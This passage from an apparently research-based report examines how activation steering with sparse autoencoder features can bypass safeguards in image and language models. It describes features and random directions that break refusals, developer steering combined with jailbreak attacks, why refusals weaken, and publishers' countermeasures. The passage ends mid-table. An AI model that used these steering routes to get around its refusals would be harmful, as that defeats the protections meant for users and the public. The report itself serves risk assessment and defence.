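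The method did much worse on violence. With steering on, Q16, a separate detector, still flagged 43.7% of the pictures from 750 violent prompts. That figure is rough because Q16 performed unevenly as an output filter in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Violence may be harder to capture with one direction than nudity because it can involve weapons, blood, injuries or just the way two figures stand.

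MACE, which retrains the model, protected better against the adversarial prompts. It averaged 1.68% on the same four sets, although its pictures matched their prompts less well. The paper's headline claim of a 20.01% improvement is hard to interpret. Kim and Ghadiyaram attribute it to a comparison with a method called SAFREE, but in their results table the two methods differ by 29 percentage points.

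All these tests assume an attacker who can only write prompts. The adversarial prompts came from existing collections, and those in P4D targeted two other defences, so the tests do not measure how well the method resists prompts designed to defeat it. They also do not cover someone who controls λ. A person running the model privately can set λ to zero, which switches the protection off, or make it positive.

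### What about adding a harmful concept?

Kim and Ghadiyaram say their method can steer towards a concept as well as away from it, and give nudity as an example. However, they demonstrate adding concepts only with harmless styles and objects, and only in sample pictures. Adding a concept may not work as well as removing it, because the rest of the model can respond quite differently to equal steps in opposite directions.

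The best evidence on harmful additions is a safety audit, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026). It found that steering with SAE features could bring back concepts that developers had erased from image models. These were mainly objects and nudity, and only rarely artistic styles or copyrighted characters. Developers who rely on erasure should therefore repeat their safety tests with steering switched on.

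Picture quality limits what an attacker can get. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* that SAE features detect and locate objects reliably but often cause severe visual damage when used for steering. When they tried to remove horses, weak steering left parts of the horse behind and strong steering ruined the picture. They mostly tested removal inside the image generator, so steering at the text encoder may do less damage, as the volunteers' ratings suggest.

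A host can control Concept Steerers more easily than a painted canvas. The user names the concept in words, so the host can run its prompt filter on the concept as well as the prompt. The host can also fix the sign of λ for sensitive concepts, so users can remove nudity but not add it. Releasing the SAE can expose more than one model, because many image generators share a handful of text encoders and Kim and Ghadiyaram designed their SAE to be reusable across models with the same encoder.

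## Does steering with harmless features weaken a language model's refusals?

Steering with a harmless feature sometimes makes a language model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) found that this was rare on average, and that steering in a random direction had the same effect about as often.

### A thousand features and a thousand random directions

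Korznikov and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories such as fraud, malware and disinformation. Without steering, the model complied with none of them. They then took 1,000 features from a dictionary that Goodfire had published for the model, turned up one feature at a time, and put all 100 requests to the model each time. They repeated the test with 1,000 random directions, each a list of random numbers scaled to a standard length. Each test produced 100,000 answers.

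Steering with a feature broke about 4.6% of the 100 refusals on average, as did steering with a random direction. Of the features, 817 broke at least one refusal, and the most effective broke 35.

In the first version of *The Rogue Scalpel*, random directions raised compliance to between 2 and 27%, depending on the model and the prompt, and features added another 2 to 4 percentage points. The abstract on the website of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, gives a lower range of 1 to 13% for random directions and describes the harm from features as "comparable".

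The number of features that broke five or more refusals is also inconsistent: it is 353 in the text and 668 in a caption. The smaller number fits the 4.6% average better. If 668 features had each broken at least five refusals, that average would limit them to a mean of fewer than seven, which is oddly close to the minimum when the best features broke between 25 and 35. The larger number may be left over from the first version.

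Features differ a good deal in how much they weaken refusals. Suppose each one had the same 4.6% chance of breaking any given refusal. The chance of breaking none of the 100 would be 0.954 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.9%, so around nine of the 1,000 features would have broken none. In fact 183 broke none. (If some requests are easier than others, the expected number is even lower than nine.)

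A host would have trouble identifying the worst features in order to withhold them. Reading the labels would not help, because the most effective features had harmless labels, on subjects such as grammar and the presentation of lists. Testing each feature on a few harmful requests would not work well either. Korznikov and colleagues found that a feature that had broken a refusal in one category had a low probability of breaking a randomly chosen refusal in another, so a feature that breaks no refusals in a short test may still break one on the next request.

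Thorough testing would help somewhat. On the figures above, the 353 worst features account for at least 60% of the harmful answers. But a host that withheld them all would lose more than a third of the sampled features, and 464 of the remaining ones also broke at least one refusal. Testing with a different set of requests would probably also identify different features.

### What does the tie with random directions mean?

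Anyone can make a random direction without a dictionary of features. If random directions weaken refusals as often as features do, most of the danger comes from being able to steer the model. A host that lets users enter their own vectors, as Neuronpedia does, would then have much the same problem even if it withheld every feature.

However, the comparison is flawed because Korznikov and colleagues steered with random directions and features at different depths in the model, and depth strongly affected the results. They compared the two under identical conditions for only one request, where features broke the refusal more often, by a few percentage points at most. On the full set, 387 random directions broke five or more refusals, compared with 353 features. Neither result suggests a large difference, but the exact tie at 4.6% is partly luck.

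There is some reason to expect a feature to disturb a model more than a random direction of the same length. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that language models absorb small changes to their activations, so that the output hardly changes. The models were less good at absorbing a push along the direction of a single concept than one along a mixture of two.

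Two things could explain why the difference is so small in practice. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim studied small pushes, and steering strong enough to change an answer may overwhelm the error correction whatever its direction. They also built their directions by comparing pairs of prompts, and an SAE's features may match the model's concepts less closely than those directions do, which would make the features behave more like random directions.

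The averages also describe features that nobody chose to weaken refusals. A user can search a dictionary for features connected with refusal, which isn't possible with random directions. Random directions also don't help with the filter gap, where steering has to supply a harmful subject that the prompt leaves out. The tie therefore applies only when someone steers for an unrelated reason and weakens refusals as a side effect. Researchers who set out to break refusals did much better than these averages.

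### How far can the figures be trusted?

Korznikov and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3 8B, judge each answer as safe or unsafe. They told it to count an answer as safe if it was incoherent or repetitive, or if it agreed to help but contained nothing harmful. This standard is stricter than that of Mishra and colleagues, who checked for stock refusal phrases.

Human reviewers checked 100 answers that the judge had marked unsafe, one for each request, and found that six were safe. If the same error rate applied throughout, the 4.6% would fall to about 4.3%. The check did not cover answers that the judge had marked safe, so it doesn't measure how many harmful ones the judge missed. A small model is also poorly suited to judging whether harmful instructions would work. This is a concern under strong steering, since Goodfire's pirate sounded fluent long after its facts had gone wrong.

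In the first version's figures for Llama 3 8B, steering with random directions produced an overall compliance rate of 17%. The rate was 27% for malware and hacking, 8% for sexual content and 6% for harmful expert advice, and no category stayed at zero. However, each category has only ten requests, so one or two easy ones could account for much of the difference between categories, and the figures would be a poor guide to which subjects need the most protection.

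The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Korznikov and colleagues tested random directions on open-weight models from several families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and the effect varied widely by model. They tested features on only one model, which had 8 billion parameters. These models are old as of late 2026, and the strongest commercial models may refuse more robustly.

Size alone does not seem to protect a model from steering. Li and colleagues found that steering had a larger effect on the bigger models in the Qwen 2.5 family than on the smaller ones. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested a newer model, Qwen 3.5 27B. They trained a copy of it to write insecure code, and used the difference between the copy's activations and the original's as a steering direction. The original model gave almost no harmful answers without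 steering, but steering it in this direction produced harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested, most of which had nothing to do with code. This shows that a newer and larger model can lose its refusals under steering. It does not show whether harmless features would have the same effect, because the direction came from a model trained on bad behaviour.

### Does it work on a public service?

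Korznikov and colleagues also ran a small case study on Goodfire's public steering API. They applied one of the most effective features from their main experiment, using the API's default settings, and got harmful answers to two requests. An appendix gives three more examples.

The case study used too few requests to estimate a compliance rate, and its feature was chosen because it had already worked. It does show that the weakness was not limited to the researchers' own software and did not depend on unusual settings. Goodfire had removed features it considered harmful from the API, but this feature had an ordinary business label and there was no obvious reason to remove it.

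The requests were openly harmful here and in the main experiment, so a good prompt filter should stop many of them. The 4.6% average is for a model with no prompt filter. In the API case study, the requests got past whatever filtering Goodfire used at the time.

### What if the developer does the steering?

Xiong and colleagues, whose attackers could only type, tested two directions that a developer might reasonably want.

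The first direction was meant to make the model more helpful by reducing refusals of harmless requests. Xiong and colleagues paired 100 harmless instructions once with the opening words of a refusal and once with those of a helpful answer, then found the direction that separated the two sets. The second direction made the model answer in JSON. It was the average difference between the model's activations on the same requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. Finding these directions required no harmful text.

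Both did their intended job in all three models, on tests of 100 prompts each.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, before and after helpfulness steering | Valid JSON answers, before and after JSON steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9% → 6% | 61% → 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% → 0% | 63% → 69% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% → 1% | 69% → 81% |

Xiong and colleagues then gave the models 400 harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench and used its classifier to count harmful answers. Both kinds of steering made all three models less safe, but helpfulness steering did more damage. It raised the number of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B answered from about 8 to 154, while the model refused only two fewer harmless requests in 100.

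JSON steering did less harm, but its effect is more surprising because a data format has nothing to do with safety. Llama 2 7B answered none of the 400 harmful requests before JSON steering and 46 of them (11.5%) afterwards. Part of this increase may come from the JSON format rather than from steering. Refusals usually begin with an apology, and an answer that starts with a bracket has already skipped it, so a model told to use JSON might also answer more harmful requests.

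Steering adds to the effect of text attacks. In one such attack, CoP, a language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target model answers it. CoP succeeded on 77% of requests with unsteered Llama 2 7B, 88.75% with JSON steering and 95% with helpfulness steering. With Gemma 7B, it succeeded on 90.3% with JSON steering and 93.5% with helpfulness steering.

Xiong and colleagues also combined steering with two other attacks on Llama 2 7B, using only 50 requests, and found smaller increases. Helpfulness steering raised the success rate of one attack from 10% to 20% and the other from 20% to 34%. JSON steering produced two more successes with the first attack and three more with the second, which could easily be chance.

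### Why do refusals weaken?

The explanations start from a refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations that goes with refusing. Researchers usually find it by comparing two averages:

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, credit Arditi and colleagues with showing that adding this direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and that removing it makes the model answer harmful ones.

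An obvious guess is that harmless steering weakens refusals because it happens to push against this direction. The usual measure of overlap between a steering direction v and the refusal direction r is cosine similarity:

cos(v, r) = (v · r) / (|v| |r|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the two lengths. The result is 1 if the directions are the same, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated.

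### A partial overlap

Li and colleagues found good support for the guess in steering directions for personality traits and opinions, which they had made from multiple-choice answers. In five of their six models, overlap with the refusal direction predicted the effect on safety, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95 when they combined steering with a simple text attack. These models answered more harmful requests when the steering direction pointed more strongly against refusal. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, showed no such relation.

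Steering towards sycophancy made models more compliant with harmful requests, as one might expect. But steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made them less compliant, apparently because that direction overlaps with the refusal direction. The latter also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. The subject of a direction is therefore a poor guide to how steering with it affects safety.

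Li and colleagues then removed the overlap with r from each steering direction before using it. This reduced the average change in compliance by only about 15 to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest, so the overlap is not the whole explanation for the effect.

A steering direction's overlap with the known refusal direction can be a good predictor of how much it weakens refusals and still cause only a small part of the weakening. For example, a model might refuse when two scores add up to more than 1.5. One score measures activation along the known refusal direction, and the other measures activation along a second direction that nobody has identified. A harmful request scores 1.0 on each, so the model refuses. A steering direction that lowers the first score by 0.2 and the second by 0.6 brings the total down to 1.2, and the model complies. Removing the overlap with the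 known direction restores 0.2, but the total is then 1.4 and the model still complies. If steering directions that lower one score tend to lower the other too, the known overlap will predict which of them weaken refusals most, even though removing it reverses only a quarter of the drop.

### Almost no overlap

Korznikov and colleagues tested the same guess on their 30 most harmful features and found almost no overlap with the refusal direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.027. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, positive or negative. The features were therefore hardly closer to the refusal direction than random directions would be. They conclude that the features must interfere with refusal in some more complicated way.

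The two papers conflict less than they seem to because they studied different directions. Traits such as sycophancy concern how a model responds to people, so it makes sense that they share something with refusal. Most features in a dictionary represent narrower things, such as a subject or a point of grammar. Testing both kinds of direction on the same model at the same depth would be useful.

A feature that has low overlap with the refusal direction Korznikov and colleagues measured could still push against another one. Wang and colleagues extracted directions from 200 pairs of prompts in three ways and tested them on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. A single direction was enough to control safety refusals, and using up to five together gave little improvement, but several distinct directions worked about equally well.

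Other evidence suggests that these directions act on shared parts of the model. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) compares refusal steering directions made in three ways and finds that they act through largely the same internal circuits. Deleting about 40% of the numbers in such a direction, chosen at random, left most of its effect intact, so the refusal signal is spread redundantly across many numbers. Different directions can presumably affect the same circuits in different ways.

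### Disrupting the recognition of harm

Steering might also act earlier, by making the model less likely to detect that a request is harmful. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found separate features for harm and refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The harm features often respond to particular words in the request, and they help activate the refusal features later.

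When Yeo and colleagues suppressed the harm features, the refusal features weakened by about half in both models, much more than when they suppressed random features. The probability of the word "I", which often begins a refusal, fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. So a steering direction that has no overlap with refusal could still prevent it by disturbing the features that normally trigger it.

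This would help explain why a feature that breaks one refusal often fails on the next. Different requests depend on different harm features, and a steering direction might disturb only some of them. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the model Korznikov and colleagues used for their features, changing only the features specific to one kind of harm rarely produced a harmful answer. Changing the features common to all kinds worked much better. So disturbed recognition of harm is probably only part of the explanation for that model.

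Xiong and colleagues found something similar with their two developer directions. Before steering, a simple classifier could tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their activations. They plotted the activations in two dimensions, with a line separating the two groups. Helpfulness steering moved 60.8% of the harmful requests to the harmless side of the line, and JSON steering moved 58.2%. These percentages are rough, because the activations have thousands of dimensions and a two-dimensional plot distorts the distances between them. Helpfulness steering also did much more damage to refusals than JSON steering, even though the percentages are nearly equal, so crossing the line cannot be the only thing that determines whether a model complies.

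### The first few words

The main explanation in *Steering Externalities* concerns the start of the answer. A language model chooses each token in the light of those before it, so the probability of a whole answer is a product of two parts:

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Refusal training seems to mainly affect how a response begins. A model that begins with an apology nearly always goes on to refuse, and one that begins by agreeing usually goes on to help. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of beginning its answer to a harmful request without refusing, and a 90% chance of continuing harmfully if it does. The overall chance of a harmful answer is then 1.8%. If steering raises the 2% to 40% and doesn't change the 90%, the overall chance rises to 36%.

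To test this, Xiong and colleagues took 125 harmful answers written by another model and measured how much steering changed the probability of each token. The change was greatest in the first few tokens and then leveled off. This fits the explanation but does not prove that the early change causes the rest. A cautious opening also does not guarantee a refusal, since some of the steered answers in the Goodfire case study began with a disclaimer and then complied.

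Two other papers connect the opening words to the refusal direction. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks the refusal direction of one small model into SAE features. Several relate to the style of refusals, but only one produces the typical opening word, "As", and that word carries the direction's causal effect. The refusal direction in this model therefore largely determines the first word.

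The other is by Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), many of them at Goodfire. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, they describe regions of activation space called basins. If an activation is slightly away from the others in its basin, the model's later layers tend to draw it back towards them. Along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B, they found two basins, one for refusals and one for compliant answers.

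They then asked the model why the sky is blue and moved only the first token of its response into the refusal basin. The model refused, and its later tokens stayed mostly in that basin without further steering. This is a single example, and it moves the model from compliance to refusal, whereas the attacks move it from refusal to compliance. Still, it shows how the two explanations could be parts of a single one, in which the direction determines which basin the first token falls into and that token influences the rest of the answer.

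Models that reason in writing before they answer may behave differently, since their first tokens are part of the reasoning. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tests steering on harmful instructions with the model's original reasoning, with reasoning it wrote while steered, and with no reasoning. It finds that reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal. Nearly all the compliance figures above come from older models that answer immediately, so they may not apply to reasoning models.

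### What about random directions?

None of this fully explains why random directions work. A random direction barely overlaps with any one refusal direction, and overlaps only slightly more with several combined. Even if Llama 3.1 8B had five unrelated refusal directions, they would together account for only about 3.5% of the length of a typical random direction (√5/64). There are more features for recognising harm than refusal directions, so steering in a random direction is more likely to disturb some of them.

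Finlayson and colleagues found that a model's layers tend to bring disturbed activations back to basins, the regions that produce coherent text. Steering might also weaken refusals because those layers restore the coherence but not the refusal. Most requests are harmless, so without the information that led it to refuse, the model might process a harmful request like any other. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by following randomly steered activations through the layers and checking where they end up.

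This uncertainty limits what a developer can learn from a steering direction's geometry. A direction that pushes strongly against the known refusal direction should probably be rejected. But a direction with no measurable overlap may still weaken refusals, as the 30 features in Korznikov and colleagues' study did, and where there is overlap, subtracting it leaves most of the effect. Developers therefore still need the safety tests that Xiong and colleagues recommend.

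## How much risk does a published dictionary add?

For an open-weight model, a published dictionary probably adds little risk, because people who want harmful answers already have easier ways to get them. A hosted steering interface can add more, especially if it gives access to a model that nobody can download. Risk here means marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people can already do.

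Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed the idea of marginal risk for open-weight models, comparing them with closed models and older technology such as web search. Their method has six steps, listed in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). Analysts specify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe existing defences, present evidence of the added risk, judge how hard it would be to defend against, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. Nobody seems to have applied all six steps to a feature dictionary, so any estimate has to draw on experiments designed for other purposes.

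The risk a published dictionary adds depends on how much of the misuse would have happened without it. Suppose 20 people use a newly published dictionary to get harmful text from an open-weight model. If 18 of them would otherwise have got it from a fine-tuned copy of the model, the dictionary has added two cases of misuse.

OpenAI used a similar standard before it released its gpt-oss models. Its 2025 paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* emphasizes how much a release would change malicious capability compared with existing technologies, because a developer can do little once the weights are public.

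Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one even when every release looks acceptable. This can happen when releases are judged one at a time, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops open-weight models.

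### Easier ways to remove safeguards

For someone who runs an open-weight model privately, the main obstacle is refusal training. According to Tse and colleagues, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo it, and even fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken it by accident. Their list of alterations that developers should test before releasing a model includes steering, fine-tuning and several kinds of direct editing. Current safeguards typically fail against everything on the list.

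Most people don't need to fine-tune anything, because others publish copies of popular models with the refusals removed. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 of these models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 repackaged versions compressed to run on consumer hardware. Not counting repackaged versions, new models appeared almost four times as fast after late 2025 as before. These counts are approximate, because a language model classified the entries and the researchers did not measure its accuracy.

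An earlier study by Sokhansanj, which Garcia and colleagues cite, found that such copies complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The average for harmless features in Korznikov and colleagues' tests was 4.6%, although the two studies used different models and requests. Steering works much better when it targets refusal directly, but finding the refusal direction doesn't require a dictionary.

An altered copy is also easier to use. It works like any other chatbot, so the user doesn't have to choose a feature or adjust a steering strength that can damage the answers. Jørgensen and Hansen, who describe feature steering as "controlled damage", call the risk added by their labelling method "insignificant compared to standard finetuning approaches". They did not measure that risk, but the comparison with altered copies supports their claim.

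### What does it cost to train an SAE?

Even if no dictionary were published, a determined user could make one, at least for a small model. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) has 16,384 features and took about four hours to make on a single consumer graphics card. Collecting activations from about 50 million tokens of training text took about two and a half of those hours, at the reported speed of 5,440 tokens a second.

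That covers numbered directions in one layer. The release includes statistics on each feature but no labels, and it does not show how well the features steer. Labelling them takes more work, but not much more. For most of the Stack Exchange forums they used, Jørgensen and Hansen ran their whole experiment, including labelling and steering tests, in under 24 hours per forum on one server with specialised AI chips. For some forums, a consumer graphics card was enough. Their method labels only a few dozen features at a time, but a person interested in one subject needs only a few.

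For a model of this size, a published dictionary saves a skilled person perhaps a day or two of computing, plus the time to write the software. Dictionaries for the largest open-weight models would save more, because collecting activations means running the model on millions of tokens, which takes more computing for a larger model.

### AxBench: simpler methods steered better

A person who wants to steer a downloaded model may do better without an SAE. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways to make two Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers. The concepts came from the labels of a published dictionary, 500 for each of two layers per model.

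A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with c = 1, i = 2 and f = 2 scores 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the score is zero, so forcing in the concept doesn't help if it ruins the answer.

Averaged over both models, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, difference in means scored 0.239, and SAE features scored 0.165. Difference in means is the same subtraction that gives the refusal direction. The supervised methods needed only 144 short examples per concept, written mostly by a language model for less than a cent in total.

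Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor automatic labels were partly to blame for the SAE result. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov responded in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) by keeping only features that passed a quick test of their effect on the model's output. The table gives scores for the larger Gemma model.

| Method | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
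| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained on examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as tested by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, retested by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, retested with selected features | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement, but part of it came before they selected any features. Their retest without selection scored well above the original, possibly because they sampled different instructions or because the judge was inconsistent. Selection works by discarding features that steer badly, along with the concepts they represent, so it shows a user which features are worth trying but doesn't help someone whose chosen subject has only a weak feature.

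Later work, including Jørgensen and Hansen's, has narrowed the gap further without closing it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that simply taking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice. According to *Look Before You Steer*, users still have to find a workable strength for each feature by trial and error.

For open-weight models, these results give less reason to worry about published dictionaries. Anyone who can steer with a published feature can also build a direction from a few examples, which may well work better. The results are less reassuring about hosted interfaces. Prompting performed best in AxBench because nothing stopped the researchers from naming the concept. On a service with a prompt filter, users can't simply ask for a forbidden subject, so even a mediocre steering method may be better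 than the alternatives.

### Reasons to expect some added risk

Searchable labels reduce the skill needed for steering. Building a direction takes examples and some programming, but a user of a labelled dictionary can type a word and move a slider. Goodfire's interactive map of features and its Auto Steer mode made this even easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Simple steering tools would help those who lack only the skill.

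This argument is much weaker where altered copies of the model exist. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users don't have to modify a model themselves, because a professional team can remove its safeguards and publish the result for everyone. Using that copy takes less skill than steering, especially since many feature labels are unreliable.

A dictionary can also contain concepts that nobody thought to look for. Wu and colleagues note that supervised methods need someone to name the concept beforehand, while an SAE learns its features without a list of concepts. This may matter most for pictures, where a posture or the way two figures relate can be hard to put into words. Searching text labels won't help much in finding such a concept, but the preview pictures in Goodfire's image tool might. No experiment seems to have tested whether features can produce harmful pictures that a carefully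 worded prompt could not, so this part of the risk is plausible but unmeasured.

Hosted interfaces reach people who cannot run a model themselves. The open-weight model Beam, for example, has 501.3 billion parameters, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026). Stored at four bits each, they would fill about 250 gigabytes, more than ten times the memory of the graphics card that Kroonen AI used. But altered models also reach people who cannot run one. Of 1,643 applications that Garcia and colleagues found using or recommending such models, 110 referred to a messaging service, where someone can talk to a bot without installing a model.

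### Which model does the host run?

The right baseline for judging a hosted interface depends on which model it runs. If the model is small and open-weight, a user who meets a refusal can often download a copy of it, or of a similar model, that has been altered to refuse less. The interface then adds risk mainly by helping people who would not find such a copy or manage to run it. Publishing the dictionary adds even less risk if users can enter their own vectors, since steering with random directions breaks refusals about as often as steering with SAE features.

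If the host runs a closed model, there is no altered copy to download. An attacker's alternatives to steering are text attacks and any fine-tuning service the developer offers. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning can also override a hosted model's safeguards. Letting users choose any steering direction on a leading closed model would therefore add more risk than any other arrangement discussed here. Its developer could not justify this by pointing to altered open-weight models, because those are less capable. Anthropic avoided most of the problem in its Golden Gate demonstration because it chose the single feature and set the strength, rather than leaving either to users.

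The risk also depends on the kind of harm. Strong steering tends to introduce errors, which could ruin technical instructions but may not spoil an abusive picture or propaganda. A host should therefore not assume that a drop in factual accuracy makes steered outputs harmless.

### Are the base models still too weak?

When Goodfire released its Llama 3.3 dictionary in 2024, it argued that publishing SAEs for the leading open models of the time did not meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because "the base model does not seem sufficiently capable for that". It also promised to track these risks and develop safety evaluations as its work grew.

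The argument was reasonable for its time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews two early tests of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. In OpenAI's test with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over internet access. The research organisation RAND found that plans made with a language model were not significantly more or less viable than plans made without one. If even a fully cooperative model gives an attacker almost no extra help, then steering a model past its refusals adds very little risk.

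The same review describes a more recent and less comforting study, from 2026, in which novices worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. The evidence on physical laboratory work is mixed, so the study does not show that novices could make a weapon.

Open-weight models have improved too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in an August 2025 test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Other leading open-weight models did about as well, and the best open and closed models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

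The latest cybersecurity evidence is from December 2026. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the two models on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Kimi, an open-weight model, matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that had been at the frontier in June. Neither finished the hardest range. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on such tasks.

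Goodfire's premise therefore no longer holds for the leading open-weight models, at least in biology. It still holds for Llama 3.3, whose abilities haven't changed since 2024, and probably for many of the small models that have dictionaries. None of these tests measured persuasion, so they don't settle that half of the argument.

The conclusion may still hold for other reasons. The publisher of a dictionary for a strong open-weight model could argue that altered copies already offer the same abilities with less damage to the answers. That argument needs checking for each release. It is weak for a new model that nobody has altered yet, and would be weaker still if developers found safeguards that resisted fine-tuning but not steering. Steering would then become one of the easier attacks, and a good dictionary would be more useful to an attacker.

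### Benefits for research and defence

Publication also helps the people who look for these problems. Korznikov and colleagues relied on public dictionaries to study refusals, Ronge and colleagues to study misleading labels, and Xiahou and colleagues to study nudity removal. Without the releases, outsiders would have had to trust the publishers' claims about what the features did.

Kapoor and colleagues argue more broadly that research on interpretability, security and safety needs access to model weights. Tse and colleagues add that outside testers can imitate attackers more realistically when they have the same public tools. Both arguments should apply to published dictionaries, which let researchers study a model's internal concepts without first building their own SAE.

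If an SAE is so easy to train that withholding one barely hinders an attacker, withholding it barely hinders a well-equipped laboratory either. But publication gives researchers a shared set of features and labels to study, so several groups can check each other's findings and correct the publisher's mistakes. Attackers mostly don't need a shared set, because one steering direction that works is enough for them.

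For small open-weight models, these benefits seem to outweigh the added risk, since the risk is slight and the research has already exposed real weaknesses. The balance is less clear for the most capable models. For those, publishers can keep some of the research value by giving vetted researchers access first, as Tse and colleagues recommend for risky model releases in general.

### Has feature steering caused real harm?

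In their published work, researchers and companies have not traced any real-world harm to feature steering. The closest case is the small study in which Korznikov and colleagues tested Goodfire's public API and got harmful answers from it.

This is weak evidence of safety. Kapoor and colleagues note that a developer doesn't observe what people do with its model when they run it on their own computers. Even an investigator who found a harmful text could not reliably tell from the words whether it came from steering, fine-tuning or a cleverly worded prompt.

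A simple calculation shows how much could go unnoticed. If there were n incidents and each had a probability q of someone tracing it to steering, the chance of no traced incident would be:

P(none traced) = (1 − q)ⁿ

If 50 incidents are independent and each has a 1% chance of being traced, there is about a 61% chance that none will be, so the most likely outcome is no reports. If a host could trace 20% of incidents, the chance that ten would all escape notice is only about 11%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a lack of reports is stronger evidence of little misuse for a well-monitored website than for a downloaded dictionary. Even for a website, it is weak evidence unless the host looks for misuse and publishes what it finds.

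Misuse of altered models is easier to see than misuse of steering. Garcia and colleagues classified 411 of the 1,643 applications they found as explicitly malicious, using public descriptions alone. No similar collection of malicious steering tools is publicly known, which is weak evidence that people with bad intentions prefer altered models. The evidence is weak because Garcia and colleagues searched for altered models by name and keyword, and would probably have missed a tool that steered an ordinary one.

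## What have publishers done to limit misuse?

Most publishers of feature dictionaries have done little to limit misuse, and their measures do more to keep users away from harmful subjects than to protect a model's refusals. Goodfire did the most. It removed harmful features, filtered the inputs and outputs of its steering API, and asked safety researchers to apply for access to the removed features. Alibaba's Qwen Team relies on a written ban. Google DeepMind announced its latest Gemma Scope dictionaries without a policy on misuse, and Neuronpedia, which hosts dictionaries from many groups, has only general rules of conduct.

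### The main releases

Goodfire launched a steering API called Ember, then released the dictionaries behind it as free downloads for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. It hoped to speed up interpretability research on leading open models.

Google DeepMind released its first set of interpretability tools, for Gemma 2, with Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues' *Gemma Scope* (2024). The second set covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and required storing about 110 petabytes of data, according to the company's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). DeepMind believed this second set was the largest open release of such tools by any AI lab.

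In April 2026, the Qwen Team released *Qwen-Scope*, with 14 groups of SAEs for seven models. Each group has one SAE for every layer of its model, for a total of 544 SAEs and about 37 million features. A reviewer who spent one minute on each feature, without breaks, would need about 70 years.

A smaller release deliberately highlights "misaligned persona" features, which are associated with a model acting like a villain or another harmful character. These features help researchers study why training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly in general. Arditi and Chen looked for them in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Neuronpedia hosts the resulting dictionaries, with labels for both models and a steering page for the Llama model.

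| Release | Harmful features removed | Rules on use | Hosted steering |
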